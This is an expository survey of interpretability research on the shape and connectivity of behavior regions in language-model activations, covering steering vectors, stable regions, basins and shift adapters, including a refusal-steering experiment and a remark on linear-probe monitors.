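# Connectivity and Shape of Behavior Regions in Language Model Activation Space

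## What is a behavior region, and what would make it connected?

A behavior region is a set of internal states of a language model that go together with one behavior, such as refusing a request, writing in bullet points or answering in French. Papers on controlling language models often mention such regions, usually picturing a cloud of points with an arrow leading into it. That picture may be right, but the states could also form a ring or several separate clouds. The shape results from training rather than design, so researchers have to measure it.

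A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers update the list by addition, a researcher can add their own vector partway through, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

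A steering vector is a fixed vector added in this way to change what the model does. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which takes the average activation at one layer over prompts that show the behavior and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. Steering then changes each activation r to r + λv, where v is the vector and λ is its strength. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for switching the language of a model's answers, used this recipe on Llama-3.1-8B, with averages over 10 million tokens of text per language and test questions in 32 languages. Its score combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance to the question. The model scored 96.4 out of 100 with one French vector, compared with about 67 when the prompt instructed it to answer in French.

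### Three different sets under one name

The *observed region* of French is the part of activation space where activations occur when the model reads French text. Researchers sample it by recording activations without intervening on them. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) recorded activations for French, Spanish and Portuguese sentences in a 16-layer model and found three clear clusters, with some overlap at layer 8 and much less at layer 16. Such a sample is a finite set of points, so its connected groups depend on which points count as neighbors. *Topological Steering* (2026) uses persistent homology, a standard tool that links points within some distance ε of each other, counts the connected groups, and repeats this for larger ε. The groups start as single points and merge into one as ε grows, and the interesting ones are those that stay separate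 over a wide range of ε.

The *intervention region* is the set of added vectors that make the model answer in French, so each of its points is a change to activations rather than an activation. Much of the evidence about it comes from *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which trains shift adapters. A shift adapter adds one vector per layer, the same at every position and for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, a French adapter has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so it is a single point in a 131,072-dimensional space. The observed region of French at layer 16 is in a different space, which has 4,096 dimensions.

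Finally, an *output region* is the set of activations at one layer that lead to nearly the same output. The stable regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) are output regions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) uses the related notion of a basin and treats language steering as a move between basins.

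Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely (with probability one) equals no activation that any prompt produces, so a steering vector does not strictly carry an activation into the observed region. The steered activation could still land extremely close to a natural one. The theorem does not rule this out, since prompts are countable and nearly every point of a continuous space lies outside a given countable set. Gröger and colleagues measured closeness for four behaviors, including French. They took the distance from each adapted state to its 8 nearest neighbors among the unmodified model's states, and divided it by the same distance among the unmodified model's states. A ratio of 1 would mean ordinary spacing. The ratio was 1.47 at the trained strength and 1.04 at half that strength, but at half strength most of the behavior had gone. The comparison states came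 from the unmodified model on held-out prompts, not from a collection of French text, so the ratio does not show whether the adapted states come near the natural French cluster.

The region a state resembles also doesn't always match what the model would write from that state. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two ways of guessing which language a model is working in. One measures which "language-conditioned region of activation space" a state resembles, and the other decodes the state into words. The decoded words leaned more strongly toward English, even where the first method gave English little probability.

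So one of these sets can be in a single piece while another is in several. In a toy model, for example, activations have two coordinates, the first for topic and the second for language. English questions about cooking sit at (0, 0) and English questions about law at (10, 0). The French versions sit at (0, 5) and (10, 5), and the model answers in French whenever its activation lies within distance 1 of either French point. The observed region for French is then two separate clumps. The intervention region is the set of added vectors that make the model answer both English questions in French. Vectors near (0, 5) or (10, 5) work for the cooking question, and vectors near (0, 5) or (−10, 5) work for the law question. Only the disc around (0, 5) works for both, so the intervention region is in one piece.

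An observed region can also be connected when the intervention region is not. Suppose activations are single numbers, with English text near 0 and French text always near 5, and the model answers in French above 3 and also, by some accident of training, below −3. The observed region is one clump near 5. But adding either 5 or −5 to an English activation near 0 makes the model answer in French, while adding 0 does not, so the intervention region has two pieces. Output regions divide the space differently again, because an answer in French can begin with "Oui" or "Il", and a single region for French would have to include many output regions.

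### A score and a threshold

"Makes the model answer in French" is not yet a definition, because models do it more or less. Let s(v) be a behavior score for the vector v, for example the share of answers that come out in French. The behavior region at threshold λ is

R(λ) = { v : s(v) ≥ λ },

the set of all vectors that score at least λ. *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning* (2014) defines the connected pieces of such a set for any function whatever. The question is also older than steering: *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (2016) asked it about a network's weights, namely whether all the weight settings whose loss (the error that training reduces) stays below a given level hang together.

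The French region depends a good deal on the score used to define it, so any description of the region has to name that score. Gröger and colleagues use adherence, which is the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer it gives when a system prompt asks for French, minus the overlap that the unmodified model has anyway. On that score, their trained adapters averaged 0.43 over 18 models, while the best steering vectors extracted from activations averaged 0.01. Yet an extracted vector reached 96.4 in *CLaS-Bench*. The results do not necessarily conflict, since the models, the extraction data and the scores all differ.

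Whether a region is connected also depends on the threshold used to define it. *An Asymptotic Equivalence between the Mean-Shift Algorithm and the Cluster Tree* (2021) gives an example of a probability density with two peaks, but the curve's height could equally represent a behavior score. The peaks reach 0.2792 near x = 0 and 0.4021 near x = 3, and the valley between them falls to 0.0348. With a threshold of 0.02, the region is one interval that spans both peaks. At 0.10, the valley is below the threshold, so the region has two pieces. At 0.30, it has one piece again because only the higher peak is above the threshold. As the threshold rises, pieces can shrink, split or vanish, but they never merge. Gröger and colleagues set the threshold at half of the trained adapter's gain in some measurements and at 90% of it in others.

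On a line, only one path connects two peaks. In more dimensions, another path may stay higher than the direct one, and then the low point on the direct path doesn't determine the threshold at which the peaks separate. *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies* (2026) defines the merge height of two points as the highest threshold at which both still lie in the same connected piece. Finding it exactly would require searching every possible path, but finding a lower bound takes much less computation. If the score stays at 0.6 or more along any one path between the points, their merge height is at least 0.6.

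### Convex, star-shaped, connected

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A filled disc, for example, is convex. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) defines a set as convex if, whenever x and y belong to it, so does tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1.

A set is *star-shaped* if it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside the set. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2024) calls such a set a star domain and the point a star point. A plus sign drawn with thick strokes is star-shaped, with a star point at its center. It is not convex, because the line between the tips of two neighboring arms crosses the empty corner between them.

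A set is *path-connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve, however bent, that stays inside the set. Mathematicians use "connected" for a slightly weaker property, but the two differ only for rather strange sets, and "connected" here means path-connected. A ring is connected because a curve can go around the hole. It is not star-shaped, because the straight line from any point of the ring to the opposite side crosses the hole. Two discs with a gap between them are *disconnected*.

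| Shape | Convex | Star-shaped | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | yes | yes | yes |
| Plus sign | no | yes | yes |
| Ring | no | no | yes |
| Two separate discs | no | no | no |

Every convex set is star-shaped, because each of its points is a star point. Every star-shaped set is connected, because a path can run straight from any point x to a star point and then straight to any point y. Neither converse holds, since a plus sign is star-shaped but not convex, and a ring is connected but not star-shaped.

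How a network works does not determine which row applies. Tětková and colleagues note that in a network of ReLUs (a common type of artificial neuron), the later layers build each decision region, the set of inputs that get the same label, from many convex patches, and a union of convex patches may be non-convex or disconnected. In the toy model above, the intervention region was the intersection of shifted copies of the French-producing set, one copy per question. If that set had been convex, the intervention region would have been convex too, because, as they also note, an intersection of convex sets is always convex. But an intersection of connected sets can be disconnected, as when two overlapping rings intersect in two separate patches.

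Checking the straight line between two working vectors is therefore a limited test. If the line leaves the region, the region is not convex, but a bent path inside it may still join the two vectors. If the line stays inside, the two vectors lie in the same connected piece, but the line between another pair might leave the region.

### The barrier

Researchers rarely report just "inside" or "outside". They report a barrier, the drop in score along a path below the level one would expect from its two ends. The measure comes from work on the weights of trained networks, where the score is usually a loss and a barrier is a hump, not a dip. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard form: the highest loss on the straight line between two networks, minus the mean loss of the two. For accuracy, where higher is better, one compares the lowest value on the line with the mean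 of the ends. Sonthalia and colleagues use a finer version that compares each point with the value a steady change from one end to the other would give there. For a path γ from a to b and a score s where higher is better, that version reads

barrier = max over t of [ (1 − t)·s(a) + t·s(b) − s(γ(t)) ].

Suppose two French vectors score 0.80 and 0.60, and someone tests five equally spaced points on the line between them.

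| Position t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Expected score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Drop | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.25, or 0.30 if measured from the plain mean of the two end scores, 0.70. Using the mean works when the end scores are nearly equal, as the definition in Kiss and colleagues assumes. With unequal ends, it would give a barrier of 0.10 even for a steady decline from 0.80 to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the line is outside the region at t = 0.75, so the region is not convex. At a threshold of 0.4, all five points are inside, although the score could still dip briefly below 0.4 between two of them.

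### What depends on the answer

If the intervention region of a behavior is convex, the mean of any number of vectors that work will also work. If the region has several pieces, the mean can fall into a gap between them. *MAST* (2026) describes something like this in a model that handles images as well as text. For each of four visual tasks, the activations formed several clusters, and the overall mean landed in the empty space between them. The directions were also close to perpendicular, so averaging shrank the vector. (The average of five perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.45.) *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise found that, for corrigibility, the directions in which different activations should move fall into clusters, which makes any single steering vector a compromise. Clusters don't always mean separate regions, as the toy model showed, and one vector did very well for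 French. Still, using a single vector looks doubtful for the visual tasks and for corrigibility.

The observed region poses a similar problem for a monitor, which is a detector that reads activations and flags a behavior when it is under way. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which divides the space with a flat boundary and flags everything on one side. That side is always convex, so a probe that covers two separate pieces of a refusal region, for example, also flags everything on the straight lines between them, including any ordinary activations there. A probe fitted to only one piece may miss the other.

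## Do the activations of ordinary text fall into separate regions?

In 2024, Janiak and colleagues looked for borders in activation space, places where a small change in the activation changes the model's output a lot. They moved in a straight line from one activation to another and measured the output along the way. It helps to know whether such borders exist before counting the separate regions that produce one behavior.

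They used patching, which means overwriting an activation in the middle of a run. Take two prompts, and let A and B be the activations of their last tokens after the first layer. The researchers ran the first prompt again, replaced A with a mixture A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers process it. If F(X) is the activation that leaves the last layer when X takes the place of A, the output has moved by

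d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

They computed this distance at 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1 and divided each one by d(1) so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the curve for this pair is flat, jumps, and then is flat again. The model's top next-word prediction is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second, and the difference between those two words' scores follows much the same curve. So over most of the line, the model predicts roughly what it would predict at one end or the other. A second pair ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and its curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts are in different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share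 one.

The conclusion about similar prompts is the weaker of the two. Dividing by d(1) hides how far the output moved in total, so a straight curve shows only that the path crossed no sharp border. Models with random weights have no stable regions, yet they also give nearly straight curves. Similarity here may also be partly a matter of ending in the same token. In a larger sample, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently did so, even when the rest of the text had nothing in common (one fragment ended "And when the", its partner "how much I am in the"). The pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After a single layer, an activation probably reflects its own token more than the sentence around it, so the borders there may separate words at least as much as meanings.

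The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token fragments from English books. The median curve had the same flat-jump-flat shape. It was sharper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family and from 1 to 7 billion in the OLMo family. It also sharpened during training, though this levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model. A sharper median could mean that the borders had narrowed, or that more pairs had a border between them. To check, the researchers took flat slices through three activations and colored each point by how closely its output resembled the output of each of the three. Early in training, the colors blend smoothly. Later, there are patches of solid color with thin borders, and in a few slices one patch seems to split in two, so both explanations may be right.

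### Many polytopes in one stable region

A network of ReLUs divides its input space into flat-sided cells called polytopes. Inside each cell the network computes a single linear function, and each wall is where a neuron switches on or off. Stable regions are far bigger than these cells. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues counted the gates (units that let part of a signal through) whose sign differed between the two ends of the line. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates switched, while the output typically crossed one border. The line must cross even more walls than this, because the count covers only one layer and misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

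This evidence about size is indirect, since nobody measured the volume of a stable region or counted the regions. The two kinds of border are related, though. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, counted how many neurons switch per unit of distance in GPT-2 Large and found a moderate rise where the output jumps.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the flat stretches, or plateaus, to the feed-forward part of each layer. This part processes each token separately, after attention has moved information between tokens. When they held the attention outputs fixed along the whole path, the plateaus barely changed, but holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed them entirely. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more, so a border that looks abrupt at the output forms gradually over many layers. Some of their prompt pairs showed no plateau at all.

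Janiak and colleagues found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but reported Google's Gemma models as an exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the later experiment turned activations toward chosen directions, while the earlier one moved them to another prompt's activation. Still, the later result suggests that plateaus are not absent from the whole Gemma family.

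### Natural activations and imitations

We would learn little about ordinary text from flat stretches if the model were equally insensitive everywhere. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) checked this by rotating activations of GPT-2 small toward random directions while keeping their length fixed. The predictions barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but they began to change immediately when the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations (covariance measures how the coordinates vary together).

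Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation. One possibility is that any model that predicts well must make similar predictions for similar inputs, which would produce some flatness around natural activations. The plateaus would then be real but need no special mechanism. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus may be learned robustness, or may arise because later layers pull small departures back toward a curved surface on which natural activations lie.

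In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built better imitations of real activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They broke down a real activation, replaced each direction with another that is active about as often, and in the best version also matched the angles between the strongest direction and the others. These imitations behaved much like real activations as destinations. When the researchers moved from a real activation toward an imitation in 100 steps, the output changed fastest at step 43 on average, compared with 41 for a real destination and 52 for a random one. The imitations were less realistic as starting points, because the plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations.

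### Sending a circle through the layers

The fullest study so far dates from 2026. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles in place of straight lines. A straight line changes an activation's length as well as its direction, because averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. And far out along a line, where activations become very long, some models' layers do little more than add a constant. A circle around the origin avoids both problems. For an activation x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, the circle is

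γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At 0° the circle is at x, and at 180° it is at −x. Choosing u suitably makes the circle pass through the direction of a second activation as well.

The researchers passed every point of the circle, γ(θ), through one or more layers, f, which produces a closed loop η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They measured *norm growth*, ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖, which is the ratio of an activation's length after the layers to its length before, and *speed*, ‖dη/dθ‖, which is how far the output moves per small turn of the input. A basin is a place where speed is low, so the layers squeeze neighboring activations together. High speed means the layers push them apart.

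Natural activations came from random positions in two large text collections, FineWeb and The Pile. The study compared them with three kinds of synthetic activation:

- *Norm-matched* activations point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
- *Shuffled* activations come from a sample of natural ones, with the values of each coordinate swapped at random among the samples. Each coordinate keeps its mean and variance, but the relations between coordinates are gone.
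- *Gaussian* activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the natural ones, so the pairwise relations between coordinates survive too.

Norm growth is modest around a natural activation and high in a ring further out. Norm-matched activations don't sit in such a low-growth area. Shuffled and Gaussian activations do, but these imitations don't lie on a small local peak within it, as natural activations often do. At many layers the imitations shrink. This is surprising because a layer can shorten an activation only by adding something that points partly in the opposite direction, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. As the imitations pass through further layers, their norm growth approaches that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model corrects them.

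Norm growth can therefore be used to distinguish natural from synthetic activations, but it doesn't show whether natural activations are in one region or many, since all of them could share a single low-growth area. To test this, the researchers drew circles through pairs of activations and measured speed over several layers (16 to 19 in Llama). Two natural activations typically sit in separate basins with a ridge of high speed between them, while two synthetic activations generally share one basin. The study calls the ridge a velocity barrier. Its height measures only how strongly the layers stretch the space between two activations, unlike the barrier defined earlier, which is a drop in a behavior score.

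The table gives the separation between natural and synthetic activations as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen natural case scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure and comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth, natural against Gaussian | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth, natural against shuffled | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
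| Ridge height, natural pairs against Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Ridge height, natural pairs against shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The norm-growth figures are the highest among the layers tested, and the separation is much weaker at some layers. The ridge figures come from 128 fresh pairs per model and support the claim that, in these three models, the activations of two unrelated pieces of text usually lie in different basins. Maps of spheres through three natural activations in OLMo show basins side by side within one hemisphere, so the basins seem to be adjacent rather than far apart.

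### Basins for refusal and for languages

Unrelated texts differ in many ways at once, so Finlayson and colleagues looked at a single behavior by turning activations along a steering vector. For refusal, they used Llama 3 8B Instruct and the usual steering vector, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They mapped how much the layers stretch the space around each token of the model's answers, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other.

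When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", each token's activation lay in a basin, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, with a shallow one on the compliance side. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the activation of the answer's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of the following tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering.

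That shows a move into the second basin can cause a refusal. It is weaker evidence about the later tokens, because once an answer has begun as a refusal, those opening words become part of the model's input and it would probably keep refusing whatever the geometry. The maps also show only a couple of requests, and after the steering most of the maps had several basins rather than two.

The researchers also compared English, Chinese and Greek, because the script of a single token is usually enough to identify the language. They built an English-to-Chinese and an English-to-Greek vector in the same way, from Wikipedia articles at layer 16. On the plane spanned by these vectors, a map around any activation shows three basins, and activations from each language fall into that language's basin. The borders form a T, with English filling one side and Chinese and Greek dividing the other. The researchers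 connect this layout with the large share of English in the training data.

They also recorded what the model would write at each point of the circle from English to Chinese. The model produced English tokens at points in the first basin and Chinese tokens at points in the second. This result matters more than the maps because it links the border between the two basins to a change in behavior, while the maps alone show only stretching.

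### Steering to the bottom of a basin

If steering works by carrying an activation from one basin to another, a fixed vector will sometimes undershoot or overshoot the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing the strength separately for each activation. Their adaptive method finds the activation's current basin, then moves the activation along the English-to-Chinese direction to the deepest speed minimum within a maximum strength. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often means the model is already writing Chinese, the method adds nothing. If neither direction has another minimum, as happened in under 0.5% of cases, it uses a fixed tuned strength.

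They compared it with the plain difference of averages, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations, and with an oracle that tries different strengths on each test case and keeps the one with the least non-Chinese output. Each test used 10,000 tokens of English text from Wikipedia or the web. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was in each script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

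| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned strength | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The adaptive method beats the tuned strength in every column, and the differences are statistically significant. On web text, it cuts non-Chinese tokens by 19% and raises Chinese ones by 4%, the improvement the study reports first. These percentages are relative, and the absolute changes are 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. For non-Chinese tokens, the adaptive method closes a little over a third of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on web text, but only about a tenth on Wikipedia. Tuning the strength helped much more than locating the basin did.

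The result still supports the basin account, because the method sets its strength using only the geometry, not the script of the output, and does better on text unlike the tuning data. But the comparison doesn't include a method that adapts the strength to each activation for a reason unrelated to basins, such as to reach a fixed distance along the Chinese direction. It's therefore hard to know how much of the gain comes from basins and how much comes from adapting the strength at all.

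### The space between two activations

All these experiments pass through points in activation space that ordinary text may never produce. On a common view, an activation is the sum of a few active features, each with its own direction. Heimersheim and Mendel give rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000. A point halfway between two unrelated activations would then have nearly 200 features active at half their original strength, unlike natural activations. In a toy space with three dimensions and at most two features active at a time, natural activations lie on flat sheets through the origin, and a line from one sheet to another passes through empty space. Heimersheim has pointed out that interpolation should therefore leave the natural distribution quickly, unless the direction happens to match a feature, and that this makes the flat stretches in his own experiments more puzzling.

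The jump in Janiak and colleagues' curves probably occurs among activations that text doesn't normally produce, so it shows how the later layers sort those activations. It doesn't show whether natural activations leave a gap there, or whether a curved path between the same two points would cross a border. Interpolating along a circular arc doesn't solve this, because a point halfway along the arc is still a mixture of two activations, even though it keeps its full length. The synthetic controls show that the ridge depends on having natural activations at both ends, so not just any two points in the space would produce it.

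The way these experiments handled context also complicates their results. Janiak and colleagues kept the first prompt in place, so when the two prompts were unrelated, the second activation was processed in a context it didn't come from. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the start-of-text marker to isolate the feed-forward layers. They did this for the main norm-growth curves, which looked similar with the context restored, and for the test that recorded English or Chinese output along the circle. A single token shows its script without any context, but refusal depends on what the user asked, so a result about context-free activations would carry over to refusal less easily.

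### Many basins, one behavior

The number of basins that English activations fall into depends on which slice of activation space one looks at. FineWeb and The Pile are mostly English, so most random pairs of natural activations from them consist of two English activations, yet there are ridges between them, which puts them in different basins. On the plane of language vectors, English activations fall into a single basin. A slice can show more pieces than a region has, as when a straight cut through the middle of a ring shows two, or fewer, if it passes through one piece and misses the others. The two basins along the refusal direction therefore may not mean that refusal has one region and compliance another.

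A behavior can continue across a real border between two basins. Suppose that in one basin the model begins its answer with "Oui" with probability 0.9 and in the next with "Il" with probability 0.9, and that the other 0.1 always goes to English words. Halfway between them, "Oui" and "Il" might have 0.45 each. The output changes quickly there, so the speed is high, but the probability of French stays at 0.9 the whole way. If "The" had most of the probability at the halfway point instead, the speed could have been just as high, but French would have nearly vanished. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the behavior itself along the path. The English-to-Chinese test did this, but between two languages rather than between two activations of the same language. The basin maps are consistent both with a connected French region made up of many adjoining basins and with one split into separate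 pieces.

There is some evidence that related basins tend to be neighbors. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian clouds, each with its own center and main directions of variation. The clouds describe where activations occur, so they may not coincide with basins, which describe what the layers do with activations. The researchers chose the number of clouds in advance, so it isn't a finding about the model. Of 670 clouds from the mixtures with 8,000 clouds, 61% had at least one cloud on the same theme among their three nearest neighbors, and 20% had three. Separate clouds for happiness and surprise, for example, belonged to a larger neighborhood of emotions. A language model judged which themes matched, and themes this broad would sometimes match by chance, but the pattern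 suggests that related regions adjoin for at least some topics.

Most clouds in Gemma group a particular token or narrow pattern of words, especially when more clouds are used, whereas most clouds in Llama cover a broad theme even when there are 32,000 of them. The same behavior could therefore be spread over many regions specific to particular tokens or word patterns in Gemma, but over a few topical regions in Llama.

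Some of a model's behavior may not depend on which region an activation is in. Shafran and colleagues looked for the part of an activation in Gemma that determines a given answer. For the continent, country or language associated with a city, using only the center of each cloud and leaving out the variation around it made almost no difference. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, using the centers alone cut accuracy from 80% to 39%, so most of that information was in where an activation lay within its cloud.

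## Do separately trained interventions for one behavior lie in one region?

The basin maps do not show whether French has one region or several. A more direct test is to score the behavior itself along a path. Gröger and colleagues did this for added vectors, so their results concern the intervention region. They trained vectors for the same behavior in separate runs, then checked whether the behavior persists along the straight line from one trained vector to another.

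### The shift adapter

Their intervention, the shift adapter, replaces the activation h_ℓ(x) that leaves layer ℓ on input x with

h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ,

where b_ℓ is the vector trained for that layer. Since every input gets the same vectors and the rest of the model stays frozen, any difference between the answers to two questions comes from the original model. The effect can still vary with the input, because the later layers process the added vector together with an activation that depends on the question.

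LoRA, the usual way to adapt a model without full fine-tuning, trains a small update to the weight matrices, so it can add a different vector for every input. But in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a LoRA trained on one layer of Gemma 3 12B added vectors that nearly all lay along a single direction, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector per layer in four base models and matched or beat full fine-tuning in several cases on mathematics problems. On 17 classification and question-answering tasks, Gröger and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.746 for shift adapters, 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unmodified models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trained parameters,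 compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

To train a French adapter, the researchers had the model answer instructions with a system prompt asking for French. They then removed the prompt and adjusted the adapter's vectors until the frozen model reproduced those answers. Most behaviors took 80 instructions and 250 training steps, and every adapter started at zero. For behaviors that follow a fixed rule, the correct answers came from the rule itself.

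The study covers 18 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and nine behaviors in three classes.

| Class | Behavior | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | French | answer in French | word overlap |
| Trait | Pirate | answer as a pirate | word overlap |
| Trait | Grumpy critic | answer as a grumpy critic | word overlap |
| Trait | Bullet points | answer as a bulleted list | automatic format check |
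| Transformation | Copy | write the input back unchanged | exact match |
| Transformation | Last word | write only the final word of the input | exact match |
| Transformation | Conditional echo | write the input back, but only if it meets a condition | exact match |
| Map | Cipher | swap the first letter for another according to a fixed key | exact match |
| Map | Lookup | give the word that a 26-entry table assigns to the first letter | exact match |

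The maps differ from the rest because their rules are arbitrary. A model may have learned French in its original training, but it can't have learned which word a made-up table assigns to the letter G, so the adapter has to store the table.

Word overlap here means token F1, which combines the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the prompted answer with the share of the prompted answer's tokens that appear in the answer. A good French answer in different words scores low, so the average score of 0.43 for French underestimates adherence. A language identifier, which is a more direct check, found the target language in 67% to 100% of answers from the LoRA-trained models, depending on the model, compared with under 1% for the unmodified models.

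### Five points on a line

The segment test starts with two adapters for one behavior, trained with different random seeds. The seed determines the random choices in a run, including which instructions the adapter learns from, so the two adapters have seen different examples. Call their trained states a and b. Each point on the line between them is itself a shift adapter,

v(t) = (1 − t)a + tb,

which mixes the two vectors at every layer in the same proportion. The researchers added the mixture to the model, let it answer held-out instructions and scored the answers, at five equally spaced points. They don't specify whether the five include the two ends. If they do, three points lie inside the line, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way.

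They summarize each line by dividing its lowest interior score by the mean score of its two ends. If the ends score 0.42 and 0.44 and the lowest interior point scores 0.42, the result is 0.42/0.43, or about 98%. This ratio can fall below 100% even when the score changes steadily between unequal ends, and a barrier measured from the plain mean has the same problem. The ratio is therefore more likely to exaggerate a dip than to hide one.

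| Line between two seeds | Median share kept at the lowest interior point |
|---|---|
| All nine behaviors | 99% |
| Ten traits, 369 lines | 100% |
| One-word answers, the lowest of the ten traits | 96% |
| Five rule behaviors (transformations and maps) | 98% |
| Copy | 100% |
| Lookup | 94% |
| Cipher | 90% |

A median of 100% means that on at least half of the lines, no interior point scored below the mean of the ends. This is a strong result because the lowest of several noisy scores would tend to fall slightly below that mean even on a flat line. If the region's threshold is half of the trained gain, the median line stays well inside the region for every behavior reported, including the cipher. At a threshold of 95%, the median lines for the cipher and the lookup table would leave the region.

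Medians don't describe the worst lines, though, and Gröger and colleagues give no minimum for the seed test. Bullet points and French, both at 100%, also make up 156 of the 369 trait lines, so they count heavily in the pooled figure. The closest figure to a worst case is the largest average barrier for any model, −0.019 in Mistral-7B, which apparently means a drop of 0.019 in adherence. That is about 4% of a typical trait score, but an average over many lines could include a few much deeper dips.

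### How far apart were the ends?

A line between two nearly identical vectors would stay inside almost any region. The cosine similarity between the two endpoints ranged from 0.91 (about 24 degrees apart) in Gemma-2-2B to 0.13 (about 83 degrees apart) in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

In Gemma, the midpoint is therefore about 12 degrees from each end. Trait adapters typically keep 90% of their gain when turned by as much as 31 degrees in a random direction, so the line in Gemma was unlikely to leave the region. The high score there adds almost no information beyond the region's width.

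The Tulu result is more informative. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.13, so their midpoint keeps only 0.57 of each vector's length along that vector's direction. Across the 18 models, trait adapters typically lost half their gain once this fraction fell below 0.70. If only one vector mattered, the midpoint should have lost more than half of the behavior. It apparently lost very little, so each vector must make up for the reduction in the other.

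This could happen if the two adapters share a component c and each also has a component of its own, so that a = c + u and b = c + w. Their midpoint is then c + (u + w)/2, which keeps c at full strength and halves only u and w. Halving a single adapter also halves c, which lowers the trait score much more. At half strength, the average score fell from 0.434 to 0.077. Two half-strength adapters can therefore score about 0.43 together even if each scores 0.077 alone.

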